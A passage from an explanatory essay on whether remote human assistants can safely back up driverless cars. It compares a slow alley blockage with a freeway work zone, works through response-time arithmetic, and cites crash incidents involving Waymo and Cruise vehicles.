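| Enough humans are free | Yes, outside a storm or power cut | Even a short queue may take too long |
| It beats the alternatives | Often, because a stopped car blocks the alley | Not for remote help, because the company can avoid freeways |

In the alley, the problem itself stops the car, which gives an assistant time to think. The assistant might notice that the truck driver is about to leave, or suggest backing out. A mistake at 5 mph also does less damage, because the car has about 1/170 of the kinetic energy it would have at 65 mph.

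The argument for human fallback still has gaps. Waymo's car in Phoenix hit a utility pole in an alley at 8 mph, apparently without registering any uncertainty about its path. Mistakes at low speed can also be serious. Koopman recalls that a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and then dragged her while trying to pull over, causing serious further injury. The car had not waited for remote help before moving. A remote assistant who can't see beside or beneath the car should keep it stopped and send someone to look.

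On the freeway, the car has much less time to spare. In the earlier example, a car takes 54 seconds to travel from the first warning sign to the taper. If it called an assistant at that sign and the assistant needed Koopman's 45 seconds, the car would have 9 seconds left to merge. If the assistant needed a minute, the car would be about three-quarters of the way through the taper by then.

Slowing to 45 mph at the sign would extend the 54 seconds to about 78. But a car that has read the sign correctly can usually merge without help, so the assistant would have enough time mainly when the car is least likely to need help.

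A test driver fits the freeway case much better, because a test driver is the human most likely to catch a silent failure at 65 mph, but a car with one is no longer driverless. Waymo already uses test drivers on freeways and has not said how long its suspension of public freeway rides will last, according to Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*.
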